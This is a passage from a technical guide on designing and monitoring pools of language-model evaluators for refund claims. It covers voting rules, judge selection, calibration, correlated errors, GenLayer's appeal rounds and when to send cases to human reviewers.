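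Waiting for each answer before requesting the next would be slow, so Brun and colleagues send requests in waves. The first wave has d requests, and each later wave has just enough to complete the lead if all the new answers agree with the leading side. With a lead of four, the first wave settles 66% of refund claims. In their simulations, tasks took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long as when all the requests were sent at once. In a test on 200 real machines with planted errors, the method was more reliable than either fixed voting or stopping at a majority for the same number of requests.

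Language models can use the rule too. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes over a million moves. They split the task into single moves and sampled answers for each move until one led by a set margin. The system made no errors. They also discarded badly formatted or otherwise suspicious responses, which tend to signal errors shared across calls.

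Their method works if the correct move is more likely than any wrong one at every step. Brun and colleagues similarly assume that a failure depends on the computer and not on the task. A misleading refund claim violates both conditions. With the copies of one model described above, a lead of four would produce a wrong verdict on 10% of claims, compared with 0.015% for independent evaluators. The copies would also reach that lead in fewer calls, 4.4 on average, so their quick agreement would look like efficiency.

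Stopping at five matching votes doesn't have this weakness, because it always returns the verdict that all nine evaluators would have reached, however their errors are related. The shop can therefore adopt this rule immediately, and switch to stopping at a lead of four only if its tests show little overlap between the evaluators' mistakes.

### Copies, complements and specialists

The calculations so far treat the next evaluator as similar to the others. In practice, the shop would choose among candidates, and the most accurate one may add nothing to the pool it already has. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, sort candidates by what they add:

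- A **copy** adds no useful information once the current judges have voted.
- A **complement** improves the panel's predictions across all cases.
- A **specialist** helps only on a certain type of case, such as damage claims.

To find out which is which, they run every candidate on a set of labelled cases. One part of the set teaches the system how to turn each combination of verdicts into a probability, and another part measures the squared error of those probabilities. Starting from an empty panel, the system adds the candidate that reduces this error most, provided that

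reduction in error − λ × cost of the call > τ.

Here λ converts cost into units of error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having, usually 0.005. When no candidate passes, the panel is complete. The system then repeats the search within each type of case to find specialists. It calls each specialist only for that specialist's type of case, so it must be able to recognise the type before making the call.

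Zhu and colleagues tested the method mainly with six small open models and the larger DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some tasks also had a program that could check answers at a tenth of the cost of a model call.

| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Average number called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows instructions (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Is a response safe (JailbreakBench) | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
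| Is the reasoning valid (GSM8K) | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| Does a program pass hidden tests (MBPP) | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 1.7 |
| Which answer people prefer (Arena100K) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| Is the answer correct (MATH-500) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

The selected judges beat the full panel on every task except MATH-500, partly because the "all judges" column combines votes in a weak way. When Zhu and colleagues used their best method for combining the full panel's votes, the full panel had a lower squared error than the selected judges in nine of ten comparisons. On LLMBar the difference was small, at 0.180 for the full panel against 0.188 for the selected judges, and the full panel made twice as many calls. Selecting judges therefore saves a lot of money for a modest loss of accuracy.

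It also handles copies well. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar candidates, the selected panel didn't change. A method that weighted all the judges by reliability counted that judge's vote five times, and its squared error rose from 0.206 to 0.286.

No single value of τ suited every task. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 reduced the LLMBar panel to two judges and slightly improved its accuracy, to 74.4%. The same change reduced the GSM8K panel to 1.3 judges, and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 63.7%. The main results correspond to λ = 0, so the cost of calls did not directly affect them. The shop could replace the squared error with the expected loss in dollars and subtract the actual price of each call.

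For majority voting, the shop would have to test candidates in pairs, because a tenth evaluator has no value on its own. A search that adds one at a time would stop at nine even if eleven were worth the money. Zhu and colleagues checked their own method for a similar problem. Over ten random splits of the JailbreakBench data, they found three pairs that would have helped although neither member passed alone.

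### How labelled cases limit the useful size

With half the labelled cases, the selected panels had about the same accuracy on LLMBar, but the list of judges and their assignments overlapped only about 25% with the original. A companion paper, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026), studies how many judges a limited supply of labels can support.

The labels have three uses: ranking the candidates, fitting the rule that combines their votes, and choosing among the finished panels. The paper's suggested default is a 1:2:1 split, which would give the shop 300 of its 600 cases for fitting.

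Whether 300 labelled cases are enough depends on the rule. The most flexible rule keeps a separate probability for every pattern of votes, so it can capture, for example, that two particular evaluators are usually wrong when they agree with each other and disagree with the rest. But nine yes-or-no votes can form 512 patterns, so many patterns would have no labelled case, and each additional evaluator doubles the number of patterns. A rule that only counts approvals has just ten possible results to estimate probabilities for.

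Zhu and colleagues compared such tables with simpler rules, like averages and weighted votes, on four datasets, using 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simpler rules had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, 11 of them by a statistically clear margin. When the system used a table, it usually chose far fewer than the seven available judges.

| Dataset | Panel size with the fewest labels | Panel size with the most labels |
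|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2.6 (50 labels) | 3.6 (800 labels) |
| LLMBar | 2.4 (20 labels) | 4.1 (300 labels) |
| SummEval | 1.5 (32 labels) | 2.5 (800 labels) |
| Arena100K | 2.4 (50 labels) | 2.7 (400 labels) |

Tables can be the better choice if the pattern of votes matters. The researchers constructed a case in which the right answer depended on the combination of six judges' votes. With 16 labels, 77% of the test cases had a pattern that was new to the system. With 512 labels, none did. The squared error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with 1,024.

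These panel sizes don't apply to a plain majority vote, which has no weights to fit. A team with few labeled examples can still use nine evaluators, but it should give them equal votes or simple weights rather than try to learn which combinations to trust.

### When to buy something other than votes

A smaller pool of more accurate evaluators can replace a larger pool of less accurate ones. The next table shows how accurate the evaluators in a smaller pool must be to meet the shop's limits, and the price per call at which that pool costs the same as nine calls at $0.05. It assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent.

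| Pool size | Highest error rate per evaluator | Break-even price per call |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | $0.05 |
| 7 | 7.6% | $0.064 |
| 5 | 4.7% | $0.09 |
| 3 | 1.8% | $0.15 |
| 1 | 0.1% | $0.45 |

An evaluator with half the error rate is thus worth almost twice the price. Shared errors usually make the better evaluator worth even more, because they reduce the value of extra votes, while better evaluators lower the error floor. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model was right 89.55% of the time with a third of the calls. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found no jury clearly more accurate than the best single judge.

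Several cheap evaluators can still beat an expensive one. Wang and colleagues had models find the faulty steps in 200 long solutions to competition mathematics problems. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b discussed the solutions, and a moderator combined their findings. Together they did better than Claude Opus 4.6 and cost $12.35 instead of $79.13. This is probably because the task was to search for faults, and one evaluator can point out a fault that another overlooks. Opus alone missed more than a third of the faulty steps. A yes-or-no vote gives evaluators less opportunity to correct each other in this way. The result also depends on which strong model is used for comparison, since GPT-5.4 alone did about as well as the three copies.

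A higher price or a different design doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a very cheap model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so 95% of the time.

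This limits what the shop could gain by letting a cheap evaluator settle the easy claims and sending the rest to a stronger one. In the main experiments with Jev, such an arrangement could match the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of nine sets of cases. But it was never more than 2 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the most favourable cut-off. Before paying for a stronger evaluator, the shop should therefore test it on the claims the current pool got wrong, since its accuracy on those matters more than its average accuracy.

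If a program can check the fact, the shop should pay for that check first. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the judges had to say whether a computer program was correct, and running the program's tests settled every case. Their method selected only the tests, since no model judge could add anything.

Few refund claims are that simple, but a program can check parts of them. Forged receipts deceived every evaluator on 1% of the bad claims in the calibration set, which corresponds to about 50 claims a year. Suppose that looking up receipt numbers in the order database costs half a cent per claim and exposes 40 of the 50. The shop would pay $500 a year, or $12.50 for each mistake prevented. A tenth and eleventh evaluator would cost $10,000 and prevent none of these mistakes.

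The lookup needs to be able to block a payment on its own. If the shop counted it as one more vote, the nine evaluators would outvote it whenever a forged receipt fooled all of them.

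## Deciding when to enlarge the pool

The shop can add votes permanently or only on disputed claims. Each evaluator added to the standing pool votes on every claim, which costs $5,000 a year at five cents a call. Extra votes on a single disputed claim cost very little, but they help only if somebody notices that the first verdict may be wrong.

### Changes that call for a larger standing pool

A pool that was large enough when the shop built it can become too small, but only some changes call for a larger one. The table starts from the pool of thirteen with a threshold of seven, which withstands one compromised evaluator when each honest evaluator errs independently on 10% of claims.

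| What has changed | What to do | Example for the refund pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have become more costly | Add evaluators | Limit of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000: 17 evaluators, threshold 9 |
| An attacker could control more members | Add evaluators | Two compromised instead of one: 15 evaluators, threshold 8 |
| Evaluators err more often, but still independently | Add evaluators or replace the weakest | 15% error instead of 10%: 19 evaluators, threshold 10 |
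| Evaluators err on the same claims | Replace or diversify members | One forgery deceives all of them on 1% of bad claims: no size is enough |
| Only one kind of mistake is too frequent | Change the threshold | 15% false approvals and 5% false rejections per evaluator: 13 evaluators, threshold 8 |

In the last row, a threshold of seven would let through 4.6 bad claims per 1,000 while rejecting almost no good ones. A threshold of eight cuts false approvals to 0.67 per 1,000 and raises false rejections to only 0.18, so the shop meets both limits without buying anything.

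New members added against an attacker need their own accounts and administrators, like the existing ones.

Shared errors and higher individual error rates both cause more wrong verdicts, but they need different remedies. To tell them apart, the shop can run the whole pool on claims it already knows are bad. If thirteen uncompromised evaluators err independently at 10%, a majority approves about 1 bad claim in 10,000. Among 250 bad claims, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is then 2.5%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.03%. If the pool approves two of the 250 while each member's own error rate is still near 10%, the members are almost certainly sharing errors. Going from thirteen evaluators to seventeen would then cost $20,000 a year without removing those errors.

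### When to repeat the calibration

He and Yu recommend treating a pool's measured error rates like a security credential, which expires and which the operator can revoke. They suggest a limit of typically 30 days, after which the pool has to pass a test on fresh cases. Some events should end the calibration immediately:

- A model or an evaluator's software changes version.
- The evidence sources or the tools that evaluators use change.
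- An outside audit finds that the pool approved something it should have rejected.
- Evaluators become too slow, or can no longer do part of the task.

They would also retire a calibration if the mix of cases shifts beyond what the test covered, or if a deliberate attack reveals a new way to mislead several evaluators at once. Because updates can happen silently, they advise treating an unexplained change as a new version unless the contract fixes the version.

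The 30 days are a guideline, which He and Yu don't support with measurements. For the shop, a full calibration every month would take 1,560 hours of labelling a year (twelve rounds of 130 hours), which is most of one person's working time. The shop would need less labelling if it recalibrated fully after any of the listed events and ran a smaller check each month.

The shop also needs a way to operate between losing one calibration and completing the next. He and Yu suggest either sending cases to people or temporarily requiring approval from all but f members, where f is the number that may be compromised. The pool of thirteen would then need twelve approvals, and even with no compromised member, 38% of good claims would fall short of that, affecting about 100 honest customers a day. The shop could use this threshold only if it had enough people to review those claims. Keeping a few tested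 evaluators in reserve would let it replace a changed model without suspending the whole pool.

### Monitoring with known answers

Between calibrations, the shop can mix claims with known answers into the ordinary flow and count the mistakes. He and Yu call for continuous tests of this kind to catch silent model updates. The number of cases depends on how small a change the shop wants to detect. If an evaluator's error rate rises from p₀ to p₁, the number needed is approximately

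n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))².

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 12% | about 1,470 |
| 15% | about 250 |
| 20% | about 70 |

In 250 cases, an evaluator with its usual 10% error rate would make 25 mistakes on average, and the shop should investigate if it makes 34 or more. An evaluator whose error rate hasn't changed will reach 34 about 4% of the time. One whose error rate has risen to 15% will reach it about 76% of the time, slightly less than the formula's 80% because mistakes come in whole numbers. The shop needs 250 bad claims to test for false approvals and 250 good ones to test for false rejections.

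A rise to 15% is worth detecting. At that level, the pool of thirteen with one compromised member would make each kind of mistake 4.6 times per 1,000 claims instead of 0.54. That would add about two wrongly paid claims and 32 wrongly refused customers a month.

Testing thirteen evaluators on both error rates takes 26 tests per round. Each test has a 4% chance of a false alarm, so a round will produce about one on average even if nothing has changed. When a test triggers an alarm, the shop should therefore retest that evaluator on fresh cases before replacing it.

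Running 250 old claims through thirteen evaluators costs about $163, while labelling 250 new ones takes about 54 hours. Old claims are good for detecting a changed model because the cases stay the same, but they can't show that customers have started sending a new kind of forgery, so the shop needs some recent claims too.

The evaluators' verdicts show how often they agree, but this can't replace testing them against known answers, because they can agree on a wrong verdict. Suppose two evaluators each make independent errors on 10% of bad claims, so they disagree on 18% of them. Fraudsters then discover a forged receipt that deceives every evaluator and start using it in half of all bad claims. The two evaluators now disagree on only 9% of bad claims, which looks like an improvement, but the pool approves at least half of them. A sudden rise in disagreement is still a useful warning that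 a model or the mix of claims has changed.

### GenLayer's appeals

A designer can also leave the standing pool unchanged and call more evaluators when someone contests a verdict. GenLayer, a blockchain whose validators run language models, takes this approach. According to GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy*, the network first picks five validators at random. One of them, the leader, proposes a result, and the others check it with their own models. If a majority accepts the result, anyone can post a bond and appeal during the waiting period that follows.

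According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, updated in June 2026, new validators first vote on whether to reopen an appealed case. If they reopen it, a new leader proposes another result, and the original and new validators vote on it together. The number of validators doubles with each further appeal until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part.

The code GenLayer publishes for simulating its fees gives the exact sizes, which that page omits. Ordinary rounds have 5, 11, 23, 47 and 95 validators, followed by 191, 383, 767 and 1,000. The first five numbers match those in CoinDesk's *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* (2025). Votes on whether to reopen a case have 7, 13, 25, 49 and 97 validators and continue up to 1,000. So a first appeal goes to seven new validators, and if it succeeds, eleven validators drawn from those seven and the original five decide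 the case.

A successful appellant gets back 1.5 times the bond, and an unsuccessful one loses it. Someone with no other interest in the verdict should therefore appeal only if the chance of success is above two thirds. A party that would gain from a different verdict can profit from appealing at worse odds. Users who can't wait can pay for all validators to vote at once, as GenLayer's *Finality* describes.

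### What an appeal can correct

CoinDesk reports that GenLayer uses Condorcet's jury theorem in its pitch deck to justify the growing rounds. The table shows how larger rounds perform when each evaluator errs on 10% of claims. In the middle column, the errors are independent. In the right-hand column, 4% of claims mislead every evaluator and the remaining errors are independent.

| Evaluators | Wrong verdicts, independent errors | Wrong verdicts, some errors shared |
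|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86% | 4.21% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 4.00% |
| 23 | 0.00005% | 4.00% |

If errors were independent, an appeal to eleven new evaluators would correct all but about 1 in 3,400 of the mistakes made by the original five. The shared error would leave about 95% of their mistakes uncorrected after every appeal, even with 1,000 evaluators.

A larger round does worse on claims that mislead most evaluators. If a document misleads each evaluator 70% of the time, a majority of five evaluators will approve the bad claim 84% of the time, and a majority of eleven will approve it 92% of the time. Appeals rely most on the theorem's requirement that evaluators be right more often than wrong, but that requirement is least certain to hold for disputed claims, which are more likely than others to contain such documents.

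Appeals also depend on who has a reason to make them. In a betting market, somebody loses money on every wrong verdict. In the refund example, an honest customer will contest a rejection, but a fraudster won't contest a payment, and the shop doesn't know which payments were mistakes. If five evaluators decide by majority, every rejected customer appeals to eleven new ones, and errors are independent, false rejections almost disappear, but false approvals stay at nearly 9 per 1,000, nine times the limit.

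The shop can compensate by making the first committee stricter. If it requires four approvals out of five, and then a majority of eleven on appeal, the system approves 0.76 bad claims per 1,000 and rejects 0.02 good ones after appeal. This takes 6.4 calls per claim on average. But the first committee rejects about 8% of good claims, and if only half of those customers appeal, 4% of honest customers never get their money. The shop should therefore send rejections to the larger committee automatically, but only once, for the same reason that it shouldn't redraw a committee after every rejection.

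### How much three models gained on real questions

Kota's prediction-market study shows how little a pool may gain when its members share errors. The table gives the results for the three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, on all 1,189 questions.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| GPT alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority of three | 82.93% |
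| Three votes weighted by stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Three models after debate | 76.11% |

The best pool therefore answered about twelve more questions correctly than DeepSeek alone, but made three times as many calls. If the models had erred independently, a majority of three would have been right about 91% of the time. But their error correlations were between 0.53 and 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong too 77% of the time. Kota calls the one-point gain over DeepSeek significant, but the paper's significance tests compare only the pooled systems with one another, so the gain may be due to chance.

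The debate result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Reading the other models' reasoning changed only 88 of the 3,567 votes, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two votes can't explain the drop of about seven percentage points, which Kota blames on persuasion. The models must have averaged about 76% before they saw one another's answers, compared with 82% when they worked alone, and the debate version's different prompts may be part of the reason. The study gives no reason to pay for a debate, but it doesn't show that debate makes models much worse.

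Agreement reached through debate was only a weak sign that an answer was correct. The models were right on 57% of the 58 questions where they disagreed at first and then converged, and on 53% of the 129 questions where they never agreed.

The votes show how much a larger pool could have gained. All three models gave the same answer on 978 questions, and that answer was wrong on 114 of them. Adding two models could not have changed any of those verdicts, because three votes are already a majority of five. Even if both new models were always right, the pool would have been right on at most 90.4% of all questions.

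### When a human should decide

A human reviewer is a better choice than more models when the pool's verdict is unreliable and extra votes are unlikely to improve it. In Kota's results, these cases can be identified by the vote and by whether the models' average stated confidence was above or below 0.91. The last column gives the estimated value of a review if a mistake costs $40, as in the refund example, and the reviewer is right 98% of the time.

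| Vote | Questions | Pool correct | Value of a human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% | $0.05 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% | $9 |
| Split | 211 | 57.82% | $16 |

If a review costs less than $9, the shop should review everything except the unanimous, confident verdicts, as Kota proposes. This policy settles 47% of questions automatically. Reviewing only the split votes would miss the 102 wrong answers in the middle row, which are half of the majority vote's mistakes. Confidence was informative only when the models agreed. On split votes, the pool was right 57% of the time when confidence was high and 58% when it was low.

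These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kota chose the confidence cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same questions, and because a reviewer would probably score below 98% on the difficult questions. The shop should set its own cut-off on one set of claims and check it on another.

Collecting more votes can cost as much as paying a person to check the answer. If every GenLayer appeal succeeded up to the round of 95, the system would have collected 275 votes. At five cents each, they would cost $13.75, enough to pay somebody $63 an hour for the 13 minutes that Bosse and colleagues' expert needed to check an answer. A person can also do things that another model reading the same file can't, such as phoning the courier or asking the customer for the original receipt.

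Other cases should go to a person whatever the vote. In He and Yu's design, the system escalates a case if it differs from those used in calibration, if a model's version doesn't match the tested one, or if the calibration has expired. For the shop, a claim involving a new type of product or a receipt in an unfamiliar format would go to a reviewer. Once reviewers have decided enough of these claims, the shop can use them as labelled cases to test whether the pool is ready to take over.

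Reviewers should look at the evidence before they see the pool's verdict. Kota cites an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. A reviewer who first reads three models' well-written reasons for wrongly rejecting a claim may repeat their mistake.
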